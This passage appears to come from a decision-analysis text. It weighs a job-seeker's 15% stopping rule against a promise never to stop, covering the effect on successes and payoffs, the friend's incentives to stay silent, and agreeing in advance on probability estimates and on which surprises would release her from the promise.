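The 15% rule adds 3 successes per hundred applicants and reduces the average payoff by only a third of a point. Promising never to stop adds 5 successes per hundred but reduces the average payoff by 5 points, because it includes attempts with almost no chance of success. A friend who counts only successes will accept the 15% rule if silence would lead to a success rate below 33%. The rate would be below 33% if the letter about sales, which she would send if he said nothing, works less than 6% of the time in the unfavourable world.

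The friend needs to know more than he would to make a simple prediction, because he needs a separate figure for each letter. When a figure is close to 15%, he may be tempted to round it up to keep her going, and she may be tempted to round it down when she is tired in the evening, so they should agree beforehand on where the figures will come from.

As with any stopping rule, she should look for other routes before she gives up. They should also agree on which surprises, such as the portfolio, would release her from the promise. If any bad news released her, she would again be free to stop, and her friend would have the same reason as before to keep quiet.
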